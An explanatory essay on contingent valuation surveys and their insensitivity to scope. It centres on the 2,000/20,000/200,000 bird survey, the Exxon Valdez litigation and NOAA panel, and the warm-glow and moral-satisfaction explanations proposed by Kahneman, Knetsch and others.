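# Warm glow and moral satisfaction as explanations of payments that ignore scale

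## How surveys put a price on public goods

Surveys that ask people what they would pay for a public good sometimes get nearly the same answer for a small amount of the good as for a much larger amount. In the best-known case, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported average answers of about $80 for saving 2,000 migratory birds and about $88 for saving 200,000. Economists and psychologists have argued over the reason since the 1980s, and much of the argument depends on details of how such surveys work.

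### Public goods and passive use

A public good, such as clean air over a city, is one that a person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Since people benefit whether or not they pay, no ordinary market forms, and economists have no price to show what the good is worth. Sometimes they can infer its value from behaviour. For example, the fuel and time that anglers spend driving two hours to a clean river partly show what the river is worth to them.

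People who care about a wilderness they will never see leave no such record. Economists use the term passive-use value for the value people place on something they will never use or visit (older texts say "nonuse value" or "existence value"). Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes it as the quintessential pure public good, because one person's satisfaction that the place exists takes nothing from another's.

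The quantity economists want to measure is willingness to pay, or WTP: the most money a person would give up to get something rather than go without it. Let U stand for the person's wellbeing and I for income, and suppose a programme would raise the amount of the good from Q0 to Q1. WTP is then the sum W for which

U(Q1, I − W) = U(Q0, I).

The person gains from the programme if it costs her less than W and loses if it costs more. For damage that has already happened, the right measure is instead the smallest compensation she would accept. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concede this in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, a review for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but explain that researchers still ask about WTP to prevent a similar accident in future because they expect people to exaggerate the compensation they would need.

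### The question and the means of payment

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people the most they would pay for a described good, usually one that is not sold in any market. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario described. A typical questionnaire describes some environmental harm, a government programme that would prevent it, and what the programme would cost the respondent's household.

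In the open-ended version, respondents state the most they would pay. This yields a figure for each person, but Arrow and colleagues distrust these figures. People rarely have to put a dollar value on a public good, so trivial features of the scenario can sway their answers. They can also name a large sum to make a point, since they don't have to pay it.

A referendum question instead gives a price, B, and asks whether the respondent would vote for the programme at that price. A respondent who follows her own interest votes yes when W is at least B. One vote shows only whether her WTP is at least B, so researchers give different prices to random subsamples and measure how the share of yes votes falls as the price rises. The median WTP is the price at which half would vote yes, and, if nobody's WTP is negative, the mean is the area under the whole curve. When many respondents keep voting yes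 at very high prices, the estimated mean depends heavily on how the analyst treats the top of the price range. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the bird survey, recalls in his foreword to Desvousges and colleagues that practitioners called this problem "fat tails".

The referendum question is attractive because it can give respondents an incentive to answer honestly. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) point out in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that a respondent can do no better than vote honestly on a single take-it-or-leave-it price, provided the government could compel everyone to pay once it adopted the policy. The payment vehicle, which is the way the survey says the money would be collected, is therefore important. With a donation, a respondent may hope that others will give enough. Bishop (2018) reports in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* that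 modern surveys seldom use donations for this reason and mostly use taxes. The choice also matters for explanations based on the pleasure of giving, since it is less obvious that people enjoy paying a tax.

### Scope and embedding

Suppose a county has 80 polluted ponds, 10 of them in its northern district. Surveyors ask one group of residents what they would pay to clean the 10 northern ponds, and the average answer is $20. They ask a separate group about all 80. This is a scope test, which compares willingness to pay (WTP) for a smaller and a larger amount of a good. If the second group's average is also $20, the survey fails the test. This result is called perfect embedding, which means that separate groups have equal WTP for a good and for a larger good that contains it. Scope insensitivity is a broader term that also covers answers that rise only slightly.

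Suppose a third group values all 80 ponds at $20 and then says that $3 of it is for the 10 northern ponds. The same 10 ponds are valued at $20 alone but only $3 as part of the package, a drop called regular embedding.

The drop from $20 to $3 is compatible with economic theory. Carson (1997) explains in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that someone who has already paid for the other 70 ponds has less money left and, if one clean pond can substitute for another, less need of 10 more. Equal answers for 10 ponds and for 80 are harder to defend. Bishop allows one case in which they would be consistent, where people want no more clean ponds once they have 10.

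The example used separate evaluation, in which each respondent judges one option alone. In joint evaluation the respondent judges several side by side, and a person who sees both "10 ponds" and "80 ponds" can notice that the second ought to cost more. According to Carson, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1980s that researchers had overlooked scope insensitivity because they had varied the size of the good within one person's questionnaire. Arrow and colleagues also rejected that design, fearing that it would make answers consistent without making them more realistic. Boyle disagrees in his foreword, arguing that shoppers see the alternatives they choose among, so a test on separate groups demands a rigour that is never required in markets. Both objections are reasonable, since a person who gives two well-ordered answers may only be trying to be consistent, and two groups may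 give the same answer because neither had anything to compare its ponds with.

A scope test can only be passed or failed, and Carson stresses that theory predicts the direction of the difference and is silent on its size. To measure the size, researchers can compute a scope elasticity, the percentage rise in WTP for a one percent rise in quantity. With WTP of W1 for quantity Q1 and W2 for quantity Q2, it is

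ln(W2/W1) / ln(Q2/Q1).

An elasticity of 0 means that willingness to pay (WTP) stays the same as the number of ponds grows, and an elasticity of 1 means that it rises in proportion. If the group asked about 10 ponds says $20 and the group asked about 80 says $40, the elasticity is ln(2)/ln(8), or 0.33, and each doubling of the number of ponds adds about 26 percent to WTP. With large enough samples, this survey would easily pass its scope test, but the average value per pond falls from $2 to 50 cents. A proportional answer for 80 ponds would be $160. Whether 0.33 is too low depends on how fast the value of another clean pond actually declines, which the formula does not measure.

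### The *Exxon Valdez* litigation

These questions concerned only specialists until 24 March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck Bligh Reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. In the same year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that the main federal pollution statutes allowed compensation for passive-use losses. The court also found no justification for government rules that ranked contingent valuation last among the methods of assessing damage. Exxon therefore faced a claim on behalf of millions of Americans who would never visit the Sound, if someone could credibly estimate their losses.

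The State of Alaska paid for a survey to put a price on the harm from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Carson and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with focus groups and four pilot surveys, before interviewing a national sample of households. The interview took about 40 minutes and led up to asking whether people would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if it meant paying a one-time tax. The pilots had also tested payment through higher oil prices, but the team chose the tax because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices unstable and because the tax drew equal or lower amounts. Where theory left a choice open, they took the option likely to lower the total, such as showing no pictures of oiled birds and counting "don't know" as a no.

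The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Economic Impacts of the Spill* gives the resulting estimate of lost passive-use value as $2.8 billion. Carson, who led the State's study, cites an estimate by Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden of $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound. Nearly all of the potential damages therefore depended on the survey method.

Within weeks of the spill, Exxon had hired its own economists, including the team at the Research Triangle Institute that later ran the bird survey. Boyle writes that the team chose its lines of research without pressure or guidance from the company. But William Desvousges, in his preface to the same volume, recalls that Exxon circulated a list of research ideas on nonuse values, the team responded with proposals, and Exxon staff commented on all aspects of the work. He adds that he had expected the bird survey to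 pass its scope test, which counts against the suspicion that the team designed it to fail.

Boyle first signed on with the government's lawyers, and Gardner Brown of the University of Washington with Exxon's, but each preferred the other side and the parties agreed to swap them. Desvousges recalls dealing with Kenneth Arrow and George Stigler during the Exxon work and calls McFadden "a third member of the Exxon economics team", which suggests that Arrow, who later co-chaired the government's review of the method, was on that team too. In *Fraught with Controversy*, a history of the economists' part in the case, Maas and Svorenčík (2017) observe that expert consulting for litigation mostly stays hidden.

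Exxon settled, so no court ruled on the survey. Carson puts the settlement at approximately $3 billion, of which about $2 billion went on response and restoration and only about $1 billion on damages to natural resources. Only the total is close to the State's estimate. Exxon then presented the research it had sponsored at a conference in Washington in April 1992, where the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable.

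### The NOAA panel

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required NOAA to write new rules for assessing oil-spill damage, so the agency had to decide whether to allow the method. Its general counsel appointed a panel of five economists and a survey researcher, co-chaired by Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel reported in January 1993.

The panel largely sided with the critics on scope. Arrow and colleagues called embedding "perhaps the most important internal argument" against the method's reliability. They thought it was a weak defence to say that people value each additional unit less, because respondents often offered a substantial sum for the first small increment, and it was hard to see why the next, far larger one should be worth almost nothing to them. The report also described the critics' own interpretation, that respondents offer a fixed sum for the feeling of having done something praiseworthy.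 The panel called this feeling "warm glow", a phrase it credited to the economist James Andreoni, although his model concerns people who actually give money.

The panel nevertheless judged that courts could use figures from such surveys as a "starting point" for assessing damages, provided the surveys followed strict guidelines. These included probability sampling, in-person interviews, a referendum question, reminders of substitutes and of the household's budget, and a preference for whichever design choice lowered the estimate. The survey's designers bore the burden of proof. A survey would count as unreliable if, among other faults, it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The requirement that surveys pass a scope test comes from that phrase. The panel did not quantify "inadequate", and researchers have disagreed ever since about how large a difference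 should satisfy the test.

The panel's advice on warm glow was less settled. It said survey designers should "deflect" the general warm glow of giving so that it does not attach to the programme being valued, but listed this among the goals that even the best existing surveys had not met. It thought the referendum format might help but was not sure. Its reasons are also hard to reconcile. In the body of the report, the panel said the glow might be real but not properly compensable. In the appendix, it accepted pleasure in the act of giving as a legitimate value, but argued that an oil spill destroys little of it because many other good causes can supply the same feeling.

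Carson and colleagues later pointed out that the State's survey already met most of the guidelines. Their list of eight points of agreement does not include a scope test.

### The standing of the method

Government agencies use contingent valuation widely. Carson counted thousands of studies in more than 130 countries by 2012, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had used the method to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. He notes that most estimates are used to compare a policy's costs and benefits and are never used in court.

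*Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods* (2017), a chapter by opponents of the method, argues that courts have not accepted it and are unlikely to, and that the damage regulations strongly disfavour it. That is an advocate's reading, but the most famous application of the method set no precedent, because the Alaska case ended in a settlement.

The referendum question became the norm among practitioners. Boyle also describes a gradual shift towards choice experiments after the *Exxon Valdez* dispute. In these experiments, respondents choose among options with different levels of harm and different prices, so they evaluate the options jointly. Bishop notes that the 2017 update of the NOAA panel's guidelines, by Johnston and colleagues, does not mention warm glow.

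## The survey on 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds

The bird survey began when Richard Dunford, one of the Research Triangle Institute economists, read in a newspaper that more birds had died by landing in waste-oil ponds in the central United States than in the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Desvousges recalls in his 2010 preface that the team chose the ponds because they were simple to explain and likely to stir less emotion than the spill. Simplicity mattered because, as Boyle writes in his foreword, the team knew it might have to explain its findings to a judge or jury.

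### The questionnaire

Desvousges and colleagues asked people about a hypothetical federal regulation that would make owners cover their waste-oil ponds with heavy wire netting to keep ducks and geese from landing in the oil. The ponds lay in the Central Flyway, a migration route used by about 8.5 million waterfowl that runs from Montana and North Dakota to Texas and New Mexico.

The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the ponds killed each year. One group read that about 2,000 died, which was "much less than 1 percent" of the waterfowl in the flyway. The second group read 20,000 and "less than 1 percent", and the third read 200,000 and "about 2 percent". The exact shares are 0.02, 0.24 and 2.4 percent. The team chose numbers that spanned the range of bird deaths in actual oil spills.

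Households would pay through higher prices. Oil companies would pass on the cost of the covers, which would make petroleum products and most other goods more expensive. The researchers reminded respondents of their income, their expenses and other uses for the money. They then asked for "the most that your household would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for covers that would prevent about 2,000 (or 20,000, or 200,000) bird deaths a year. They avoided the words "willing to pay", which had confused people in pretests.

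The researchers had tested drafts on 199 people. Some worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the final version placed the ponds in remote, thinly populated areas. A more serious problem was that people often tried to guess what the covers would cost, when the researchers wanted to know what the birds were worth to them. The team therefore added a sentence in bold type, just before the payment question, saying it was important to know what protecting the birds was worth to the respondent.

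In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two Georgia malls, one in the southern suburbs of Atlanta and the other in more rural Gainesville. They accepted adults who were not full-time students and paid them nothing. Respondents filled in the booklet themselves, usually in 10 to 12 minutes. Because Atlanta is outside the Central Flyway, few of them were likely to hunt or watch these birds, so their answers should mostly reflect passive-use value. The 1,205 participants each received one version at random.

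### The answers

The team excluded 350 of the 1,205 answers, or 29 percent. More than half, 206, contained no number. Another 95 people answered $0 but gave a reason that the researchers read as a protest, such as that their household should not have to pay or that higher prices were a bad way to raise the money. The team also dropped 18 very large answers, nearly all because they exceeded a quarter of the respondent's income, and 31 that had too much influence on the results according to a statistical procedure. Almost all of the 31 were for $1,000 or more.

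Such heavy cleaning could distort the comparison if it removed a larger share of some groups than others. It removed 28 percent of the first group and 30 percent of each of the others, so it probably did not create the flat pattern. Desvousges and colleagues also report that other cleaning rules led to the same conclusions. But while everyone had to give a reason for their answer, the team used the reasons to discard zeros and never positive amounts. Someone who named $50 because they wanted to support conservation in general would have stayed in the data.

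| Bird deaths prevented each year | Share of flyway shown to respondents | Answers kept | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

The averages differ little between the groups, and the median answer was $25 in all three. Since a few large answers can dominate an average, the researchers also used two tests that do not assume the answers follow a particular distribution. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test pools the answers of two groups, ranks them from lowest to highest and checks whether one group holds more of the high ranks. Its p-values for the three pairs of groups ranged from 0.15 to 0.46. The permutations test compares the differences between the averages with those that chance alone would produce,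 and its p-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.43. Neither test gives much reason to think that any group valued its programme more than another did.

Regression models, which adjust for the characteristics of respondents, gave slightly less uniform results. In the model that fitted best, predicted WTP was $59, $59 and $71. A second model gave $81, $80 and $123, and the figure for the largest programme differed from the other two at roughly the 10 percent significance level. Desvousges and colleagues gave this result less weight because the model fitted the data worse. Even if the second model deserves full weight, a rise from $81 to $123 for a hundredfold increase in birds is a scope elasticity of only 0.09.

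The amounts people named depended to some extent on how they felt about waterfowl. In the better-fitting model, people who had hunted waterfowl named larger amounts in all three groups, and so did people who agreed that any death of migratory waterfowl is a serious problem. Household income made no detectable difference, and the number of birds had little or no visible effect. But the models explained very little of the variation between people, and the researchers thought this might indicate that something other than ordinary economic preferences had produced the answers.

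### How much the data can rule out

A failure to find a difference can mean that there is none or that the survey was too small to detect it. The published figures are enough to tell how far each applies here. The gap between the largest and smallest programmes is $8. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one random sample to another, is

√(187²/288 + 166²/281) ≈ $15.

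The 95 percent interval for the gap therefore runs from about −$21 to +$37. The data are compatible with a modest decrease, no change, or an increase of two-fifths or slightly more over the original $80.

The results are not compatible with anything close to proportional valuation, which would have required an average of $8,000 for 200,000 birds. They also rule out much weaker responses, such as the scope elasticity of 0.33 in the earlier pond example, which would have meant an average of about $370. The actual averages give an elasticity of ln(88/80)/ln(100), or 0.02. At the top of the interval it is 0.08, and closer to 0.1 after allowing for uncertainty in the $80 as well. At 0.1, ten times as many birds would add about 26 percent to WTP.

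Desvousges and colleagues concede in a footnote that their samples would have had to be at least twice as large for the differences they observed in their preferred model to be statistically significant. The survey therefore cannot establish that people gave exactly the same answer, but this does much less to weaken the claim that their answers hardly rose. With groups of this size, a true gap of about $41 would have produced a significant result four times in five, so the survey would very probably have detected a doubling.

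The figures also support the NOAA panel's doubts that answers are flat because each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose the true gap is $37, the top of the interval. The first 2,000 birds would then be worth 4 cents each to the average household, and the next 198,000 about a fiftieth of a cent each. The value of saving a bird would have to fall by more than 99 percent after the first 2,000, even though the population is 8.5 million.

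### The companion surveys on oil spills

The same team asked 1,607 other shoppers in the two malls about oil spills. Some read about a plan for local response centres, which would prevent 90 percent of the environmental damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons. Others read the same description and then learned that regional centres would also prevent 75 percent of the damage from larger spills. The larger plan therefore included the smaller one and added protection against spills like that of the *Exxon Valdez*, which was 220 times the 50,000-gallon limit.

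About half of the respondents answered an open-ended question. They offered an average of $144 a year for protection from small spills and $95 for protection from all spills, with a median of $50 in both groups. The average for the larger plan was $49 lower, with a 95 percent interval of roughly $15 to $83, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If people were paying a fixed price for a good feeling, the two averages should have been equal.

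People might sometimes reasonably pay more for a part than for the whole. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, suggest that people may know or like one part of an environmental good better than the whole, as residents might with a familiar chain of lakes. This seems unlikely to apply to small oil spills. The reversal in the answers about oil is also a reason for caution about the bird survey, because the same researchers used the same methods in the same places. Something other than the value of the good evidently affected those answers, and it may have affected the answers about birds too.

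The remaining respondents received a price between $10 and $1,000 and said whether their household would pay it each year. Desvousges and colleagues included this format partly to answer defenders of contingent valuation who blamed open-ended questions for poor results. The share of yes answers fell from 69 percent at $10 to 30 percent at $1,000 for small spills, and from 67 to 38 percent for all spills. The two patterns did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that the yes-or-no format also failed the scope test.

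That conclusion is much weaker than the one about birds. In the team's preferred model, estimated WTP was $240 for small spills and $354 for all spills, with standard errors of $85 and $126. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −$184 to +$412, so the larger plan could be worth well over twice as much as the smaller one. The researchers estimated that they would have needed samples about three times as large for a gap of the size they observed to be statistically significant.

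The estimates were so imprecise because many people agreed to pay the highest price. Across the two plans, 34 percent of those asked to pay $1,000 a year said yes, although only 3 percent of those who answered the open-ended question had named $1,000 or more. The researchers thought it implausible that a third of households would pay about 3 percent of an average respondent's income, and suspected that people had taken the stated price as a hint about a reasonable amount. When they left out everyone who had received the $1,000 price, estimated WTP fell from $212 to $114 for small spills and from $436 to $125 for all spills. (The starting figures differ from those above because the researchers used smaller samples to keep the comparison fair.) An estimate that depends so heavily on one price is a poor basis for a scope test, whether the survey passes or fails.

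Desvousges had expected the oil-spill surveys to attract more attention than the birds. In 2010 he remarked that they had "gone virtually unnoticed".

### The objections

The bird survey used shoppers in two Georgia malls, who do not represent the American public. The team said it wanted to compare groups, not to estimate damages for a population. Each shopper received a version at random, so the groups should have been similar in age, income and interest in birds, and the researchers found that they largely were. That is a good answer to the objection about representativeness. However, people who stop for 10 minutes on a shopping trip may read less carefully than people in a long interview at home, and respondents who skim past the number of birds cannot take it into account.

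The open-ended question is harder to defend. The NOAA panel distrusted the format, and the use of round numbers is one reason to agree. If most people choose among $25, $50 and $100, a small increase in value may not change the amount they name. The team's only evidence that another format would have given the same result was the yes-or-no survey on oil spills, which was too imprecise to show it. That survey also asked whether households would agree to pay higher prices, rather than how they would vote in a referendum, the format the panel later recommended. However, rounding can hide only modest differences. If people had valued the largest programme at several times the smallest, many would have moved from $25 to $50 or $100.

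The percentages are also open to objection, because "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent" sound almost the same, and even "about 2 percent" is a small share of a large population. A respondent who cared about the survival of the flock might reasonably have concluded that none of the losses threatened it. Carson uses the term metric bias for the general problem of researchers defining a good in one unit while respondents think about it in another. Desvousges and colleagues had included the percentages to help respondents, because people in focus groups for an earlier study had often tried to calculate them.

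Respondents also said whether they thought covering the ponds would significantly affect the flyway's bird population, which allows a partial check of the objection. If they had been paying to protect the population, those who expected no significant effect should have offered less. The regressions showed no clear difference between their offers and everyone else's in any of the three groups, although the estimates were imprecise. People who regarded any death as a serious problem did offer more, and the number of deaths should have mattered to them whatever the percentage. The objection may explain the similar answers for 2,000 and 20,000 birds, but it is less convincing for 200,000, where respondents saw a different percentage as well as a much larger number.

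The proposed remedy may have caused more trouble than the percentages. All three versions described the same netting over the same ponds, so a respondent who tried to guess her household's share of the cost had no reason to name a higher amount for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. The pretests had shown that people often thought this way. The sentence in bold type may have stopped them, but we can't tell from the answers whether it did. If it failed, the flat averages were partly estimates of the cost of wire netting. A version that required covering more ponds to save more birds would have separated the two possibilities, but it would have changed the number of ponds along with the number of birds.

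In their 2010 contributions, neither Boyle nor Desvousges withdrew the findings. Boyle admitted that the experiments "may seem overly simplistic in hindsight" but credited them with pushing researchers to describe more carefully the goods they ask about. Boyle thereby partly accepted the critics' case, since better descriptions would help little if people could not respond to quantity. Desvousges mentioned the debates about accuracy only briefly and emphasised that the scope test had changed how economists design such surveys. According to Heberlein and colleagues, Schkade and Payne replicated the study in 1993. A repetition with the same questionnaire makes a chance result less likely, but any fault in the wording would carry over.

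### The missing explanation

The researchers who ran the survey did not attribute the result to warm glow. They wrote that their study "does not determine the cause of this failure" and concluded only that contingent valuation was too inaccurate for assessing damages from lost passive-use value. They knew of the moral satisfaction explanation, since they cited the 1992 paper in which Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch interpreted such answers as payments for moral satisfaction. Carson notes that Kahneman and Knetsch also borrowed Andreoni's phrase "warm glow" for what they thought respondents gained. The NOAA panel mentioned the bird survey in its report and repeated this interpretation as the critics' view.

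The bird survey did not directly test that interpretation. Respondents were considering higher petrol prices, which are an unlikely way to get the pleasure of giving, although they might have enjoyed naming a generous figure. Before the payment question, those who thought it important to protect waterfowl rated five possible reasons for doing so, including their own enjoyment, other people's enjoyment and the birds' place in the ecosystem, but the satisfaction of helping was not one of the five.

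## The view that people buy moral satisfaction

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) uses "moral satisfaction" to mean the good feeling of having contributed to a worthy cause. If contributing to a small programme feels about as good as contributing to a large one, people will offer about the same amount for each.

One person's money can do little about a large problem, and the case for this view starts there. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) imagine asking someone the most she would contribute to prevent deaths from starvation in Africa this year. If she were answering as a buyer, she would state the most her household could pay before she stopped preferring an Africa without famine to the famine she expects. Kahneman and Ritov call that reading far-fetched. She knows that some relief will arrive whatever she does,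 that it will not reach everyone, and that her $10 will hardly change the total, but she can be sure of the satisfaction of having given it.

This account also avoids attributing strange preferences to people. Suppose someone offers the same amount to end famine in Ethiopia as to end it in all of Africa. If she is buying an end to famine, her answers imply that she cares nothing about famine elsewhere in Africa once Ethiopia is safe. More plausibly, she thinks both are good causes and would feel equally good about supporting either one when she considers it alone. The averages in the bird survey raise the same difficulty for treating offers as purchases of the outcome.

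### The Vancouver survey

Kahneman and Knetsch's main evidence of embedding came from a telephone survey in greater Vancouver. As Heberlein and colleagues recount, interviewers first told all respondents about a broad set of public services that included education, health, police, roads and environmental services. They then asked three groups different questions.

The first group said how much they would pay for better environmental services, which the interviewers described as wilderness preservation, wildlife protection, parks, disaster preparedness, control of air pollution, water quality and the treatment of industrial waste. They then said how much of this total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of the disaster share should go to rescue equipment and trained personnel. The second group said how much they would pay for disaster preparedness, then how much of that should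 go to rescue equipment and personnel. The third group said only how much they would pay for rescue equipment and personnel. The table gives the average answers, with medians in brackets.

| Good | Began with environmental services (66 people) | Began with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Asked only about rescue (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
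| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The answers to the opening questions were $136, $152 and $123, although each good was supposed to include the next. Kahneman and Knetsch found no significant differences between the medians, which is perfect embedding. The bottom row shows regular embedding, because rescue equipment was worth $123 alone but only $14 within the broad package. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that the value such a survey assigns to a public good is "demonstrably arbitrary".

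The way people divided their totals supports that conclusion. On average, people who began with environmental services gave rescue equipment $14 of their $29 for disaster preparedness, and people who began with disaster preparedness gave it $75 of their $152. Both shares are about 49 percent. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how much rescue equipment mattered within disaster preparedness, even though the dollar amounts differed by a factor of five. The medians do not show the same match, so it may be partly luck.

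The economist V. Kerry Smith published a severe criticism of the survey's quality. One of his objections, which Carson endorses, was that people who valued environmental services heard disasters mentioned only briefly in a list of seven services, while the disaster preparedness group heard a long description. The first group therefore had little reason to think they were paying for everything in that description, even though their package formally included disaster preparedness. Carson adds that respondents tend to doubt that a vague promise to improve many things at once will deliver much, which could explain why people were willing to pay less for the package than for one of its parts.

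These objections apply less well to the comparison between disaster preparedness and rescue equipment, which is more specific. The average fell from $152 to $123 and the median from $50 to $25. Carson says theory predicts this result, but only the direction of the change supports him, because the difference between the medians was not significant.

The groups were also too small to establish that people valued the goods equally. In the bird survey, the standard deviation was about twice the average. If these answers varied as much, the $13 gap between environmental services and rescue equipment would have a standard error of about $44 and a 95 percent interval from about −$73 to +$99. People could have valued the whole package at 80 percent more than the rescue equipment, and the difference might easily not have shown up in the survey.

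Kahneman and Knetsch used the word "embedding" for two effects in their original paper, then separated them into regular and perfect embedding in their published reply to Smith. The distinction matters because most economists accept regular embedding as normal. Randall and Hoehn (1993), in *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, point out that a change from $123 to $14 discredits the method only if a good's economic value should not depend on the package around it, a premise that Kahneman and Knetsch needed but did not establish. Kahneman and Knetsch did reject the idea that substitution and budgets could produce such a large drop. But after their reply, the Vancouver evidence for moral satisfaction rests mainly on three similar averages from groups of about 70 people.

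Rescue equipment is also an odd good for demonstrating moral satisfaction, because residents of Vancouver might need rescuing themselves and so had a selfish reason to pay for it. Kahneman and Ritov later wrote that their account applies particularly to goods with only passive-use value.

### The ratings of satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch needed evidence beyond the flat answers, because without it "moral satisfaction" might just be a name for whatever makes those answers flat. They therefore ran a second study, which asked people how much personal satisfaction they would get from contributing to various public causes, without mentioning how much anyone would pay. The causes with high satisfaction ratings tended to be those with the highest WTP.

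Kahneman and Ritov extended this work in 1991 with 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. They described 37 public problems in the style of newspaper headlines, each with a one-sentence remedy. One headline reported that pollution was reducing the fertility of reptiles on the Mexican coast, and the remedy was a programme of hormonal treatment. Some visitors stated how much they would voluntarily contribute to each remedy if it were an entry on their tax form. Others read 19 of the problems and rated the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Other groups rated the importance of each problem or their support for government action.

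The researchers averaged the answers for each problem and compared the rankings that the different questions produced. The rank-order correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, were very high. The problems that people found most satisfying to contribute to again attracted the most money, but so did the problems that people rated as most important.

### The argument in four steps

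The two studies by Kahneman and Knetsch support an argument of this form:

1. The amount people say they would pay hardly changes with the quantity of the good.
2. The satisfaction of contributing hardly changes with the quantity either.
3. People offer more for causes that would give them more satisfaction.
4. Stated payments therefore buy satisfaction and do not measure the value of the good.

All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because people might pay for some other reason that produces the same pattern. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether the premises are true and whether moral satisfaction explains them better than other explanations do.

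### Lakes and wilderness areas

Well before the Vancouver survey, Kahneman had claimed that payments hardly rise with scale. At a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop in 1984, he presented a short telephone survey that asked Ontario residents how much tax they would pay to maintain fishing quality. It covered the lakes of the whole province and of two regions, Muskoka and Haliburton. His graph showed three similar curves, and he concluded that people would pay almost as much for any one region as for all of Ontario. At the time he thought that people were expressing ideological values rather than economic ones. Kahneman and Knetsch repeated the finding in 1992, describing WTP for all the lakes as "only slightly higher" than for those in Muskoka.

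Carson read the amounts off the original graph and found that WTP for all of Ontario's lakes was about 50 percent higher than for Muskoka's. He also notes that neither publication reported a statistical test, although later authors often cited the finding as established fact and as the most damaging criticism of contingent valuation. His correction is fair, since few people would call 50 percent slight. But Muskoka is a small part of the province. Even if it held a tenth of Ontario's lakes, the gap would mean a scope elasticity of only 0.18. The survey is therefore poor evidence that payments don't rise at all with scale, but somewhat better evidence that they rise slowly.

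The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues ran a larger test, sponsored by Exxon. They asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent commercial logging in different wilderness areas of the western United States, including Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) and Washakie (0.7 million). If people cared about the amount of wilderness, they should have offered the most for Selway-Bitterroot and the least for Washakie. Diamond and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.42) and concluded that such surveys do not measure economic preferences for environmental goods.

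The Kruskal-Wallis test they used ranks all the answers and checks whether the groups differ in any way. Because it doesn't use the prediction that larger areas should attract more money, it is less likely to detect that pattern. Carson and the economist Nicholas Flores fitted a straight line to the same data and found that average WTP rose by about $59 for each additional million acres, with a one-sided p-value of 0.01.

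The straight line is better suited to the question but is not conclusive. A few large answers can affect it more than they would a test based on ranks, and three areas are too few to separate the effect of size from whatever else people knew or liked about each place. Carson also had a stake in the result, having led Alaska's study of the oil spill. Diamond, Hausman and Kahneman, on the other side, had interests too, having all testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies.

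Another comparison in the same data is more informative. Diamond and colleagues also asked 297 people about protecting all 57 wilderness areas, of which Selway-Bitterroot makes up about a tenth by acreage. The average was $78.90 for all 57 and $28.54 for Selway-Bitterroot alone. Chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. According to Carson, this is the only comparison in the study that requires no assumption about what respondents thought would happen to the other areas.

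An increase from $28.54 to $78.90 for about ten times as much land is a scope elasticity of 0.44. A proportional increase would have reached about $285, so the value per acre fell by more than 70 percent. Still, the critics' own survey easily passed this scope test, which it should have failed if people were paying a fixed price for a good feeling.

A mixture of motives could explain the result. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann argue in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation* that moral considerations often motivate at least part of what people offer. If part of each offer pays for satisfaction and the rest for protecting land, the total will rise less than in proportion to the acreage. But the same thing will happen if people value additional wilderness less once they have some, so we cannot tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

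### Satisfaction and quantity

The premise that satisfaction hardly changes with quantity is plausible for a gift of a given size. Writing a $20 cheque is the same act whether the money goes towards 10 ponds or 80. But someone might well feel better about contributing to the larger project. To test the premise directly, researchers could ask separate groups how satisfying it would be to contribute to each project, and check whether the ratings stay level when the payments do.

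Without such ratings, the hypothesis can fit any result. Carson notes that Kahneman and Knetsch allowed for WTP to vary with moral satisfaction. If people offer the same amount to clean 10 ponds as to clean 80, we can say that both feel equally good, and if they offer more for 80, we can say that cleaning 80 feels better.

The most quoted version of this complaint comes from the economist Glenn Harrison, who wrote, "I call my utility 'jolly'," and added that what Kahneman and Knetsch called theirs was their own business. Utility is the economists' word for whatever a person gets out of a choice. Harrison argued that renaming it "moral satisfaction" places no restriction on what people will do, so no observation could count against the hypothesis.

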